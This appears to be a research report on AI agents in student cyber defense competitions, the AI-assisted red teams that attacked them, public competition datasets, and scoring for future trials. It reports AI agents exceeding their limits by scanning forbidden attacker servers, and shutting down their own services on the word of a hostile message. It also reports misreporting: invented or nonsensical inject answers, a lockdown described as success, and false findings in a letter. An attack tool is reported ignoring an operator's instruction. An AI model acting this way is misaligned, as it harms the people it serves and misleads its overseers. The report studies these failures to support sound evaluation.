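Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes Claude's first two entries. Claude came tenth of 28 teams in an eight-hour qualifier for the Western region, and seven weeks later it came sixth of nine in the 16-hour regional. The 2026 results come from sources outside Anthropic. Qweary, the locksmith who attacked at both the Western regional and the national final that year, reports that an Anthropic team finished fifth of nine at the regional in March. A month later it finished seventh of 11 at the national final, according to Qweary and The Star.

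| Event | Place | Teams it beat | Known inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 | lighter attack, outdated software |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 | no physical devices |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 | no physical devices, 30–40 agents |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 | up to 32 agents, veteran attackers |

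The seventh-place finish is fairly well supported, since a reporter and a participant each give it separately. Qweary is the only source for the fifth-place finish. The student teams' universities provide little evidence about these results. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) counts ten teams at the final and leaves out the AI entry. The public index of posts by Anthropic's red team includes the 2025 account but, through June 2026, nothing about the 2026 entries.

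The results in the table are too hard to compare to show a trend. The opponents got harder from qualifier to regional to national final, where Claude faced the ten best student teams in the country. Only the Western regional appears twice, and Claude's gain there was one place, which could be the result of one student team doing badly that weekend. In 2026 Anthropic also gave each student team $100 of Claude usage, so Claude's opponents could use Claude too.

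Claude placed in the top quarter in three of its seven 2025 competitions, though Anthropic writes that it often did so. Neither CCDC event was among the three. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* describes Claude as outperforming nearly all its human competitors in basic hacking contests. That may be fair for the puzzle contests aimed at beginners, but at the regional Claude beat only three of the eight student teams.

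### How unequal were the conditions?

At the 2025 qualifier, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the students, so Claude's tenth-place finish probably overstates its ability. However, Anthropic's staff had accidentally given Claude an old version of the software it used to run commands, which made it worse at everything, and it isn't known which of the two effects was larger.

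For the regional, the staff improved that software and gave different agents different jobs, such as securing machines or responding to incidents. Students had to protect vulnerable security cameras, but Claude did not, because Anthropic could not reproduce the full physical setup. Anthropic reasonably counts this as an advantage for Claude, since each camera gives attackers another way in. The regional also included customer phone calls and the staged removal of machines, which are awkward tests for software. Anthropic does not explain whether Claude faced either one.

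A year later the AI team had no camera, no thermal printer and no control panel for a simulated hydroelectric plant. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt the team. Attackers used the panels to set off sirens at the students' tables, and students who unplugged theirs lost points. The AI team avoided the sirens, but Qweary does not explain how the organizers scored the missing panel.

Two Anthropic research fellows ran 30 to 40 agents at the regional, and the team at the national final had as many as 32, against eight students. Thirty-two agents are not equivalent to 32 people, because several may be waiting for one another or repeating the same work. The amount of computing they used would be a better measure of the team's resources, but Anthropic does not seem to have published it.

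The red team's assignments at the final put Claude at a disadvantage. Two red team veterans, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the AI team, while some of the students faced crews that included newcomers such as Qweary. Cowen and Anderson used Claude Code in their attacks, so Claude was on both sides of that match.

### Services and business tasks

Anthropic claims that Claude kept its services running at the 2025 regional through attacks that hurt the students' services more. It gives no uptime figures, and the final ranking doesn't show whether Claude lost its points on services or injects. In 2026, however, the AI team had less uptime than most student teams and lost more points to the red team, according to Qweary. Both accounts could be true, since the events were a year apart and the second network was larger.

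In the national final, the AI team had up to 32 agents available to search for the red team's hidden malware but, by Qweary's account, failed to remove it in time. The test was hard, though, and only one of the ten student teams succeeded.

Claude submitted an enormous number of inject answers at the 2026 regional, which Qweary believes was more than all the student teams combined. The volunteer judges found over half of Claude's answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. Every team received the same injects, so Claude could have submitted more than eight teams combined only if it answered many of these tasks repeatedly or the students left most of theirs unanswered. In either case, the number of answers is a poor measure of how much of the work Claude finished.

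It would also create work for the judges, who had less than a minute for each item at the previous year's regional. A team of agents can use up that time by submitting hundreds of plausible documents, and incident reports would cause the same problem if a trial rewarded teams for filing more of them. The Northeast region's penalty for very poor reports therefore seems wise.

### The aquarium and the philosopher

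One server at the 2025 regional played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher who entered Claude in the competitions, told Axios that a person can stop it with a keystroke. Claude kept receiving pictures of fish made of text characters until they filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Its software then summarized the session for a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the login attempt, and Claude never got into the server.

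Claude failed here because it could not handle a screen that kept changing and a flood of text overwhelmed its memory, not because it lacked security knowledge. Human defenders in a trial could fill an AI attacker's context on purpose, and organizers should probably count that as a legitimate defense because a company could do it too. This tactic might no longer work, because the agents that took over AISI's hardened network in late 2026 kept going for a median of 15 hours or more.

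Memory also seems to have contributed to a stranger failure at a Western qualifier. Whenever its context was nearly full, Claude wrote a summary of its progress to a file and continued from that summary. This generally worked well, but the summaries eventually turned into mock philosophy, with headings about existential truths and categorical imperatives. Anthropic says it still doesn't entirely understand why, and compares the episode to other odd behavior by its models during long tasks.

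In its status report, Claude described a router that was dropping traffic, a website that was down and a sales system that was closed, and treated all of this as success. It wrote that "Lockdown is the essence of protection" and ended the report with a small program that would loop once a second forever without doing anything. The competition awards points for working services, so the lockdown Claude had argued for would forfeit those points.

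One possible explanation is that each summary kept the idea that a locked system is safe but dropped the reason the system had to be open. An AI attacker that works from its own summaries could lose track of its goal in the same way, for instance by collecting more and more passwords and forgetting the database it was supposed to reach. A scoreboard would show only that the attack had stalled, and the blue team might get credit for stopping it. Evaluators would have to read the agent's logs to find out what had happened.

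### A letter to the red team

On the second day of the 2026 regional, each team had an inject that involved printing a message on its thermal printer. The AI team didn't have one, so it printed a letter to the red team on an ordinary printer. In the letter, the AI team boasted that Claude did not sleep or get frustrated. It also claimed to have located the server the attackers used to control their malware, found several backdoors and filed seven incident reports.

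According to Qweary, the address Claude gave did not belong to any of the attackers' control servers. One of the backdoors Claude reported was real, but Qweary had planted it on all the team's machines as a decoy, hoping the defenders would remove it, feel safe and miss better-hidden access. Qweary thinks this worked. Claude's seven incident reports therefore don't mean it removed seven intrusions, and a trial that counted a blue team's detections without checking them against the attacker's records would make the mistake of assuming they did.

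The red team replied to Claude that the address was wrong and hinted that it should look more closely at some of its own services and files. Just afterwards, another attacker took down the team's router. When the router came back, the agents began restoring services, then started switching them off again, apparently because they believed the attackers had compromised those services. The agents eventually corrected themselves, but they lost a lot of time, and many services recovered slowly.

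According to Qweary, the agents acted on a hostile message because it arrived through a channel they trusted. That is plausible, but the router failed at almost the same time and could have caused some of the confusion. The agents' logs might show whether it did. The message was also partly true, since the attackers were inside the network. Claude's mistake was to let its opponent decide which systems to distrust and then to shut them down before checking.

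People make similar mistakes. At the national final, an attacker posed as a member of the orange team on the internal chat system, and a student team handed over a username and password. Claude's case stands out because the agents did so much damage to their own network in response to one message. A company whose AI defenders can disconnect servers should presumably require more evidence than a single message, or a person's approval, before they do so.

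Claude then began scanning and probing the red team's real control servers, which blue teams may not do. Qweary complained, and the organizers spoke to the AI team about the rules. The national penalty for attacking outside systems is disqualification, so the AI team seems to have been treated leniently. Perhaps the organizers saw it as an experiment or didn't consider a scan serious enough. This rule is easy for an agent to break because it makes sense for a defender to want to track down an attacker's server. In a trial, the organizers should block forbidden connections on the network instead of relying on instructions to the agents.

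The student teams' use of Claude created a different weakness. One attacker broke into every team's router, reached the machines where the teams kept the keys to their Claude accounts, and retrieved all the blue teams' chats with the model during the event. Students had presumably described their problems and plans in those chats. A blue team that uses an AI assistant therefore also has to protect its chats, since an attacker may learn more from them than from anything else on the network.

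### How the 2026 red teams used agents

At the national final, AI mostly sped up repetitive work. Dan Borges, a security engineer, wanted to put malicious software on several dozen machines, and his agents did the repetitive part while he planned the next stage. "I can go fast, and I can go wide," he told a reporter. One of the agents then started installing the malware on Borges's own computer to find out what the malware did.

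Cowen and Anderson relied on Claude Code so heavily that they sometimes went out for food while it worked. They still gave their agents narrow tasks and tried to catch serious mistakes, and Cowen insisted that the agents were only as good as the people using them.

Qweary built a more elaborate system called Swarnam, which runs on Claude Code. *Building Swarnam* (Qweary, 2026) describes eight agents with separate specialties, such as scouting a network or keeping access to it, and a coordinator that directs the work. The agents communicate by reading and updating shared text files, which record the state of each target, the access they have and the methods the blue team has already discovered. This costs less than having the agents message each other, and it discourages them from straying into each other's jobs. A human attacker who joins late can also read the files and continue from there.

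The human operator picks the targets and decides how much Swarnam may do without approval. Swarnam's work ranged from trying default passwords to multi-step attacks in which it took over one machine and used it to reach another. At the Western regional, less of this happened in parallel than you would expect from the design, because the specialist agents could not use the hacking tools directly and the coordinator had to run them for each agent in turn. By the middle of the first day of the national final, one copy of Swarnam could not keep up. Qweary started a second one and had the first write the second one's instructions so that the two would not interfere with each other.

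Qweary had to check Swarnam's work as well as direct it. Qweary repeatedly told Swarnam to erase the record of its commands on each machine, and found out that it wasn't doing so only by watching the screen. Swarnam could also be very noisy. Logs of the crew's activity shared by another attacker contained one badly formed request after another, each slightly different from the last. A student who looked at that traffic would have had good reason to suspect an automated attacker.

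According to Qweary, the same crew had full control of eight Linux machines, and despite the noise, the students never discovered the hidden access there, although they had removed the hidden malware in time. This is one of the more worrying observations from 2026, but the crew's four attackers, who had mixed experience, had Swarnam's help, and nobody can separate their contributions from Swarnam's.

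Anthropic's safeguards interrupted the attackers too. One copy of Swarnam began refusing all red team work at the Western regional. Several crews' agents refused to touch a simulated water treatment plant at the national final, and Anthropic flagged Qweary's account overnight but approved it again by morning. From the outside, an attack that an agent refuses to carry out looks the same as one the blue team prevented. AISI avoided this problem in its Zero Energy test by having the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Leaving them on would test the product an ordinary customer can buy, which may be useful, but organizers would have to record every refusal separately.

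### Thirty findings and eight students

Qweary's findings rose from 5–10 per event to more than 30 in a single day, which is likely to be the most quoted result from these events. One of the earlier events had 45 blue teams, so a shortage of targets can't explain the lower counts.

By then, though, Qweary also had most of a season's experience, and Swarnam had analyzed recorded traffic from past Western competitions, which indicated the kinds of passwords and services to expect. Swarnam also kept a list of every machine the attackers controlled, which Qweary considers its biggest benefit. With better notes, an attacker who used to lose track of successful break-ins would file more findings even without breaking into anything new. The count probably reflects both new break-ins and better record-keeping.

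In something closer to an experiment, eight advanced cybersecurity students joined the red team at the Western regional, four using Swarnam and four working without it. Qweary calls the difference in output between operators with and without the tool "immense" and says everyone who used or watched it agreed. Qweary gives no scores for the two groups to support this.

Even with scores, the comparison between students with and without Swarnam would be weak. Qweary does not say how the students ended up in each group, and the keener or more skilled ones may have chosen the tool. The groups attacked the same networks at the same time, and Qweary was passing access to teammates throughout the event, so students without Swarnam may have benefited from that access. Technical problems kept the students with Swarnam from using it properly for much of the first day, and some went back to simpler attacks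 or to their own Claude accounts. The Swarnam group also got personal help from the tool's author, which the comparison group presumably did not.

Eight people are also too few to clearly show anything but a very large effect. Suppose that organizers had assigned the groups at random and that all four students with the tool had outscored all four without it. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, so chance alone would produce that result once in 70 times. There are 16 ways to pair a student who had the tool with one who didn't. If the student without the tool had scored higher in just two of those pairs, chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable to the tool about once in 18 times.

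Qweary wasn't a neutral observer either. *Building Swarnam* explains that the tool was meant to test the thesis that AI on both sides will widen attackers' advantage over defenders. Its success also brought Qweary speaking invitations and interest from potential employers. But in the same posts Qweary describes refusals, setup failures and ignored instructions, and concedes that the students who worked by hand may have learned more. The posts read like honest accounts by someone who was impressed. They are reasonably good evidence for events Qweary witnessed, such as the letter and the rule violation, but not for the size of the tool's effect.

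The logs of Claude use may provide better evidence. The organizers and Anthropic routed the sponsored accounts on both sides through a logging system, although it caused problems for the red team on the first day. Together with the scoring records, the logs might be enough to tell which findings came from agents and how often a person had to step in.

### No AI attacker worked alone

None of these events tested an AI attacker working without human direction against human defenders. In 2025 Claude defended against a human red team. In 2026 people directed AI tools against students, some of whom also had AI help, and other people directed AI tools against a team of AI defenders.

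One of Cowen's agents came closest to attacking independently while he was getting lunch. It noticed that a blue team had installed new software, looked up the software's default password, broke into the machine and passed the password to the other agents. The New York Times reporter whose article The Star reprinted appears to have been in the room when Cowen discovered this, so the account doesn't depend on an Anthropic employee or the author of a tool. But Cowen had chosen the target and started the agents, and his opponents were the AI team, so there was probably no human defender to notice the break-in.

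Qweary was especially proud that some of Swarnam's hidden access kept working unattended until the final second. That access came from a scheduled task, which repeats the same action at set times and needs no intelligence once installed. Human red teams have left such tasks behind for years. An autonomous attacker would have to react when the students locked it out, but at the final Qweary was there to decide what to do next.

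The 2026 events also took place before much stronger models became available. In the week of the national final, Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed 73% of AISI's expert-level security tasks, but Anthropic had released it only to selected organizations. Claude's letter at the Western regional was signed as coming from Opus, an older line of models. The refusals and need for supervision that spring are therefore poor guides to what an AI attacker could do against a student team now.

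## What data have the competitions released, and what is it good for?

Organizers have published recordings of competitions going back to at least 2009. The recordings show people attacking networks, in many cases while other people defend them, so they could provide human results to compare with an AI attacker's. Most are packet captures, which are copies of network traffic. A few releases also contain logs from the machines or the scoring database. Unfortunately, the best logs of attackers' actions come from a competition without defenders.

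### The main releases

The best-documented CCDC recordings come from the national final. LANDER's *NCCDC logs-20170413* (2017), an entry in a data archive at the University of Southern California, describes about 1.1 terabytes of traffic from the 2017 event, or 803 gigabytes compressed. Ten student teams defended a comic book retailer with an online shop, checkout terminals and three remote locations. Other LANDER entries describe captures from the 2011, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2016 finals. Researchers must apply for the 2017 data, which the archive plans to offer until 2030.

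Traffic from regional competitions is also public. CERT (2012), a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded all red and blue team traffic at that year's Mid-Atlantic event, where students defended a fake medical network. *Public Datasets (PCAPs)*, a list kept by the developers of the intrusion detection program Suricata, includes captures from that region. Trisul, which makes network-monitoring software, has published a multi-part analysis of the Western region's captures and another of the traffic from the 2018 DEF CON final.

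Order of the Overflow released files from the 2020 and 2021 DEF CON finals that include network traffic, a database of game events, a record of the game's state, and the teams' requests for help. Those requests reveal faults that a table of scores would not show, such as the expired flags of 2020. The organizers later stopped hosting many of the files because heavy downloading had raised their storage bills, and they now direct people to DEF CON's own media server.

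The University of California, Santa Barbara designed its December 2010 iCTF contest partly to produce research data. According to *Hit 'em Where it Hurts*, 72 teams with 900 students took part. The public dataset is meant for studying situational awareness, which is how well defenders understand what is happening on their network and why it matters.

The US service academies' Cyber Defense Exercise resembles CCDC, except that students build their own networks. For the 2009 exercise, researchers at West Point recorded network traffic at three places and collected some server logs.

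In the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition (CPTC), student teams act as consultants hired to find a fictional company's security weaknesses. Each team attacks its own copy of the company's network, which nobody defends. The organizers record activity on both the attacking and the target machines. Hurricane Labs' *Global Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition Industry Resource List* offers the data from 2018 and 2019. Hurricane Labs' *How to Use the 2019 CPTC Security Dataset in Splunk* explains that the 2019 logs are on a server at the Rochester Institute of Technology, divided by type so that users can download only what they need.

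| Event | Years | Contents | Documented size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National CCDC final | 2011–13, 2015–17 | traffic | 1.1 TB (2017) | by application (2017) |
| Mid-Atlantic CCDC | 2012 and possibly others | traffic | – | on Suricata's public list |
| Western CCDC | – | traffic | – | public when Trisul analyzed it |
| DEF CON finals | 2013, 2018, 2020, 2021 | traffic; game database for 2020 and 2021 | – | DEF CON's media server (2020, 2021) |
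| iCTF | 2010 | situational awareness data | – | public at release |
| Service academies' exercise | 2009 | traffic, alerts, some server logs | 15.3 GB | missing from its old address |
| CPTC | 2018, 2019 | machine logs, alerts, connection records | 119 GB (2018) | Rochester server (2019) |

Some of this data is already unavailable. FKIE-CAD's *CDX CTF 2009*, an entry in a catalogue of intrusion datasets, says the service academies' data is no longer at its old location and asks readers for a working link. Netresec marks the 2015 captures from another student contest as temporarily unavailable. Anyone who builds a benchmark on such data should keep a copy, but that may not always be possible, since LANDER's entry for 2017 says archiving isn't allowed.

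### From a stolen flag to the connection that carried it

Network traffic shows which machines connected, when, and how much data they sent, as well as the content if the connection wasn't encrypted. Host logs, which the machines keep, record actions such as logins and program starts. A score database gives times and outcomes. Each is much more useful when combined with the others.

Suppose the database from an attack-defense final shows that the organizers planted a new flag in team 4's mail service at 14:00:00 and that team 9 submitted it at 14:03:20. A researcher searches team 4's traffic between those times for the flag and finds it in two connections. The first came from the organizers' system at 14:00:00 and delivered the flag. The second was opened from team 9's address at 14:02:41, and the flag left through it nine seconds later.

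The attack is therefore somewhere in what team 9 sent during those nine seconds. The theft happened at 14:02:50, half a minute before the database recorded it. If team 4's machine kept logs, the researcher could also look up which program read the flag at that moment.

This search fails if team 9 disguised the flag in transit. The researcher would then have to examine every connection from team 9 to that service in the 200 seconds between planting and submission, possibly dozens. Inaccurate clocks also cause problems. If team 4's machine ran 40 seconds slow, its log would put the theft at 14:02:10, before the attacker had connected. The service academies' data may contain a much larger clock error, because the sample log entries in the FKIE-CAD catalogue are dated November 2011, more than two years after the exercise. The machines may have been set to a fictional date, or someone may have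 filed another year's logs under 2009.

During the 2021 DEF CON final, players received anonymized traffic, but the organizers released captures that were not anonymized, so researchers may be able to learn more from them than the victims could during the game. Even with addresses, identifying who devised an attack is harder than identifying who used it, since teams copy one another. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015) tried to attribute attacks among the 20 teams of the 2013 final using both what each team sent and how it behaved toward its opponents.

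A capture contains only the traffic that passed the recording point. At the 2017 national CCDC final, that point was the central switch connecting the teams to the red team and the scoring system, so the recording may not show an intruder moving between two machines inside one team's network. At another event, CERT missed most of the traffic because the contest ran in the cloud.

### Labeling traffic by where it comes from

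Testing an intrusion detector requires knowing which traffic was hostile. *Toward Instrumenting Network Warfare Competitions to Generate Labeled Datasets* describes how Sangster, O'Connor and colleagues tried to label traffic from the 2009 exercise almost automatically. A National Security Agency red team of about 30 people attacked the networks of eight military colleges for eight hours a day over four days. The researchers put one traffic recorder next to the red team, one just outside West Point's defenses and one inside them.

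Traffic at the red team's recorder was mostly hostile, so the recording location served as a rough label for hostile traffic. The other two recorders were outside and inside West Point's filters, and traffic that appeared only at the outside one was what the filters had stopped. Comparing the two recordings is a simple way to measure one part of a defense, and it would work equally well with an AI attacker.

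The labels were rough because the red team also sent harmless email and web requests to hide its attacks, and the researchers didn't have the detailed red team logs needed to separate the two. The recording contains constant scanning and a 15-minute flood of connection requests, but little of what happens after a successful break-in, because West Point suffered no major compromise.

### Reconstructing what attackers did

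The CPTC logs make it possible to follow an intrusion action by action. *Characterizing Attacker Behavior in a Cybersecurity Penetration Testing Competition*, by Munaiah, Rahman and colleagues, does this for one team in 2018. The dataset has more than 500 million events from six teams, so the researchers started from seven flaws the team was known to have found and worked backward from the victims.

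One victim was a chat server with 888,220 events. An intrusion alert there gave the researchers a time, 11:15:41, and the attacking machine's address. A record from that machine at 11:13:06 showed that it had been running a program connected to the chat server's database for 27 seconds. The researchers concluded that this session probably set off the alert. They couldn't be certain, because the logs listed running programs only every 30 seconds and this record came more than two and a half minutes before the alert.

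Describing all seven flaws took 47 events, three of which came from the team's written report because they were missing from the logs. Two researchers then independently labeled 44 events using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. They disagreed about the goal in 16 cases and the method in 19, often because someone had judged an event in isolation. For example, a login with a valid password might be an intruder's first entry or a move from one machine to another, depending on where the password came from.

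*Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Meyers, Almassari and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to all ten teams at the 2019 final. The organizers had collected just over four billion log entries. The teams reported 98 discoveries of 37 different flaws, and the researchers reconstructed 45 of these discoveries from beginning to end. For the other 53, either the logs or the teams' reports lacked essential information. For example, the logs didn't record commands typed inside two important programs, though the organizers fixed this for one of them the next year.

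Of the 45 complete timelines, 21 began in the first three hours of play, 22 in the next three, and only two in the last seven. The teams probably still had flaws left to find, since the previous year's teams together found only 29 of the 74 that the organizers had planted. They may have been writing their reports, which were also part of the job. An AI attacker that kept finding flaws after six hours would look better than these students, but possibly only because it had less report writing to do.

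The study's averages are less reliable than these counts. Teams played from 7 to 10 p.m. on Friday and from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on Saturday, but the researchers included the night in between in the time to discovery. Their averages of 517 minutes for one category of flaws and 596 for another both fall between 3:30 and 5 a.m., when no team had access to the network. The slower category has only 13 timelines, so moving a single discovery from just after the break to just before it would lower that average by about 51 minutes, most of the 79-minute difference between the categories. Anyone who compares an AI attacker with these students should count only hours of play.

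Meyers and colleagues also trained software to label events. Trained on 2018 data and tested on 2019 data, it had precision and recall below 40%. When the researchers combined the two years and held out one event at a time, both measures rose to about 85% or more for labeling attackers' goals. This test was easier because the software could learn from neighboring events in the same attack. A trial on a new network would be more like the first test, so people would still have to do much of the labeling.

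Attackers' own accounts are incomplete too. *StealthCup* (2025) describes a contest in which players had to avoid detection. Its organizers found that the players used 28 techniques also used by a real state-sponsored group. The players' write-ups covered 19 of them, and traces in the data confirmed nine, such as listing a machine's users or its running programs. These figures add up to 28, so the nine were presumably steps that no player thought worth writing down.

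### Where the recordings mislead

Competitions contain far more attacks than ordinary networks do. Sangster and colleagues estimate that about half of a typical competition's traffic is malicious. If a detector catches 90% of malicious connections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 99% of its alarms are genuine when half the connections are malicious. When only one in 10,000 is malicious, fewer than 1% are genuine. A defender who did well with the first set of alarms might stop investigating the second.

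The harmless traffic can also differ from the attack traffic in artificial ways that make attacks easy to detect. In a well-known dataset that DARPA sponsored in the late 1990s, all the malicious packets had one of two values in a field that limits how far a packet can travel, and researchers built a detector that used only that field. The 2009 exercise reduced this problem by having 20 people use the services by hand, but scripts still produced some of the traffic. The networks were also cut off from the internet, so the recordings lack the stray and malformed traffic that real defenders have to ignore.

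Encryption limits what researchers can learn from newer captures. Eight of the 12 core services at the 2017 final, including web, email and file transfer, used protocols that don't encrypt by default. A company today would encrypt most of that traffic, so a recording would show which computers communicated but very little of what they sent. Old captures therefore make an analyst's job look easier than it is now.

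For a trial, the most serious gap in the data is information about the defenders. A capture may show that a student cut off an attacker's connection at 11:20, but not whether the student had recognized an intrusion or was restarting the server for some other reason. The students' incident reports would help. NCCDC's rules allow the release of network activity but require students to leave their reports in the competition area. The organizers could still publish the reports, but none of the CCDC releases described here seems to include any.

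The 2009 data is a partial exception because it includes West Point's emails to the judges about suspected attacks, though these show only the suspicions that the team captain decided to pass on. Savin, Asseri and colleagues wrote in *Battle Ground* (2023) that they knew of no published study that labeled the commands defenders type. Their own study recorded attackers' keystrokes and screens. It measured typing accuracy as the length of a finished command divided by the number of keys pressed, so a 23-character command that took 26 key presses scored 0.88. They hoped this would reveal fatigue, which would be at least as interesting to measure in defenders at the end of a long day.

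MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, went further by combining data from a hacking experiment with questionnaires and psychological tests, but that dataset, too, is about attackers.

Another problem with public data is that an AI attacker may have been trained on it. The study of the 2019 competition lists all 37 flaws and goes through one attack command by command. If organizers rebuilt that network to compare an AI attacker with the ten student teams, a model trained on the paper would start with many of the answers. A model can also study the data shortly before an event, as Swarnam did with the Western region's old traffic. LANDER's application process reduces this risk for the national captures, but someone may still have shared them.

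### The AI logs from 2026

The most relevant recordings for a trial may be the logs of sponsored Claude use at the 2026 Western regional, but neither Anthropic nor the organizers seem to have published them. Even a full release would have gaps. According to Qweary, the organizers handed out keys for using Claude directly when the logging system caused trouble on the first day, and work done with those keys probably wasn't logged. Qweary also ran one copy of Swarnam through a personal account, and some of the student attackers switched to their own personal accounts. The logs may therefore be missing some of the most productive work, which would make the attackers look more dependent on manual methods than they were.

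Privacy would also complicate a release. The chats that an attacker stole from the blue teams included questions about billing, and other chats may contain passwords. Organizers would have to remove such material without deleting the exchanges that explain an attack.

A 2025 contest for AI-assisted puzzle solving used a stricter rule. Teams received credit for a puzzle only if they submitted complete conversation logs or an unaltered record of their agent's actions, according to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026). If a log jumped to the right answer without showing how the team got there, the team received no credit for that puzzle. This rule gave players a strong reason to leave logging turned on, which players at the Western regional did not have.

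### What a trial could do with old recordings

The CPTC timelines could serve as a modest human benchmark for the part of an attack that doesn't depend on defenders. Organizers could check whether an AI attacker finds its first flaws sooner than the students did and how long it takes to exploit them. They would need a new network of similar difficulty, because of the training problem, and would need to start the AI inside the network, as the students did. The comparison would not measure stealth, since the students had permission to attack and no reason to hide.

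The national CCDC captures, by contrast, show professional attackers facing live defenders on ten identical networks. Researchers could use them to measure how long attackers typically kept a connection before losing it, but would first have to identify which connections belonged to the red team and why each one ended. Meyers and colleagues report that earlier researchers used traffic from the national finals to find signs of compromised machines and to reconstruct an attack. LANDER's description of the 2017 data listed no research results when the archive last edited it in 2018.

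Organizers could also replay old traffic as background, so that a blue team has to pick the attack out of it. They would have to change the addresses and times to fit the new network. They would also have to remove the old attacks, because the 2017 captures include connections from machines that the red team had already taken over. If some of these stayed in, defenders could report an intruder from 2017, and the judges might count that as a false alarm.

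Replayed users also don't react to what the defenders do. If a blue team accidentally blocks all its customers, real customers would complain or give up, but a recording keeps sending the same packets. Trials would still need service checks and people playing customers to measure how much a defense harms the business.

Practice for analysts is probably the safest use of the data. Before a trial, several blue teams could investigate the same recorded intrusion, and the organizers could compare what each team found and how fast. They could use the results as a rough measure of skill to match the teams that face the AI attacker with those that face a human red team. The exercise would also show whether the teams know how to use the monitoring tools.

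A recording can't replace live defenders, however. Suppose organizers rebuilt the 2017 network and had software repeat everything one student team did. At 11:20 the software would lock the account that the red team had used in 2017. An AI attacker using a different account would keep its access, although a live defender who saw its login might have locked that account instead. If the AI attacker used the same account, it would lose access at 11:20 however carefully it had behaved. Its stealth would not affect the result in either case.

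## Which parts of the scoring can measure an AI attacker?

Some parts of the scoring measure fairly directly how far the attacker got, how long it went unnoticed, or how much it harmed the business. Other parts combine these outcomes or depend on what rival teams did.

| Element | What it measures | What distorts it | In a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service checks | whether customers could still use the network | outages the defenders cause; services faked for the checks | keep, with deeper checks |
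| Red team penalties | break-ins that someone recorded | ceilings on losses; how fast attackers write | change: use machine logs |
| Incident reports | attacks the blue team noticed and understood | guesses; writing skill | change: charge for false reports |
| Injects | office work done under attack | writing skill; other teams' answers | keep the tasks, drop the points |
| Stolen flags | places the attacker reached | one script repeating a theft; copied attacks | keep, counting each place once |
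| Rebates for recovered flags | thefts the victim found in its traffic | search programs; teams that know their own flags | change: charge for wrong claims |
| Defense points | escaping a breach that hit someone else | whether anyone attacked | drop |
| Total and final rank | overall performance against the other entrants | the weights; who entered | drop |

### Totals, ranks and rivals

A team's total score reflects both the attacker's success and the team's office work. At CyberForce in 2025, 2,500 of the 10,000 available points depended on the red team, and another 2,500 depended on a video briefing and a set of security documents (Department of Energy, *2025 CyberForce Competition Expectations*, 2025). Students submitted the video and documents before the day of the attack, so the attacker could not affect that quarter of the total. Office work counts for even more in CCDC, where business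 tasks called injects are worth about half the available points in regions such as ALCCDC and the Northeast.

Even without the office work, a team's total score can fail to reflect a successful attack. In one of the 12 draws in *Cybersecurity AI*, a team gained 100 points by stealing a flag but lost 100 uptime points. It tied 200 to 200 with a team that had captured no flags.

A rank depends on who else entered. An AI attacker that comes third among five red teams would come first if the two best stayed home, without capturing anything more. (An AI team's place in a CCDC may not even be official, because NCCDC excludes exhibition teams from the rankings. That might be why Dakota State counted only ten teams at the 2026 final.)

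A high rank doesn't prove that a system did anything. In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, each system earned up to 400 points per program per round. A system that left a program alone earned 200 if nobody broke into it and 100 if somebody did. fuzyll calculated from the published data that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500. That would have earned third place and $750,000, and the winner scored 270,042. The estimate may be too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked against untouched ones.

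fuzyll considers the design sound and thinks the result shows how hard the problem was. That may be a fair defense of a contest, but a trial needs a scale on which doing nothing scores nothing. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, warn that a single security number can encourage bad security. They tested their own scoring formula by simulating a variety of strategies to see whether an unrealistic one could do well. Trial organizers could do the same with an idle attacker and an idle defender before anyone plays.

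Other scores depend on rivals. DEF CON attack scores, for example, changed when the best team stole more flags. Similarly, in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), one system's proof of a flaw could defeat a rival's patch and so lower the rival's accuracy, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025).

Defense points are the least useful for a trial, because under Order of the Overflow's rules a team earns one only when another team suffers a breach. With one AI attacker and one blue team, nobody could earn a defense point. With ten blue teams, no team would earn one if all ten prevented a breach.

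*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) describes how organizers of the Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round tested every repaired program against attacks written in advance as well as the competitors' own. They gave the competitors' attacks less weight because a team could have registered fake rivals and had them launch attacks it already knew how to stop. A trial can similarly give the AI attacker and the human red team the same fixed list of targets on identical networks.

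### How far the attacker got

A stolen flag is good evidence of access, because the attacker normally has to reach the place where the organizers put it. Iowa State's student competition also makes attackers plant flags of their own. According to ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, a blue team loses 100 points for each flag that attackers capture or plant. Capturing a flag shows that the attacker could read the data, and planting one shows that it could change the data. With read access to a company's order database, for example, an intruder can steal customers' addresses. The ability to change the database would also let the intruder redirect their deliveries.

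In an attack-defense final, a team collects a new flag from the same place every tick. Suppose an AI attacker breaks into only the mail server and takes a flag every six minutes for five hours, ending up with 50. Another AI attacker goes from the web shop to the order database and then takes control of every account, collecting one flag at each stage. It has only three flags but has done far more damage. A trial should therefore count each place once. The repeated flags can still be used for timing, since the first shows when the attacker arrived and the last shows roughly when it lost access.

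Organizers also need to know whether a flag was still there to steal. If a defender deletes the file containing the flag, even an attacker with full control of the server won't find it. The checker described by Sanz-Gómez and colleagues distinguishes a working service with its flags intact from one whose flags are missing or altered. It also has separate codes for a partly working service, an unreachable service and a fault in the checker itself. With these codes, organizers would not mistake a lost flag or a broken checker for a good defense.

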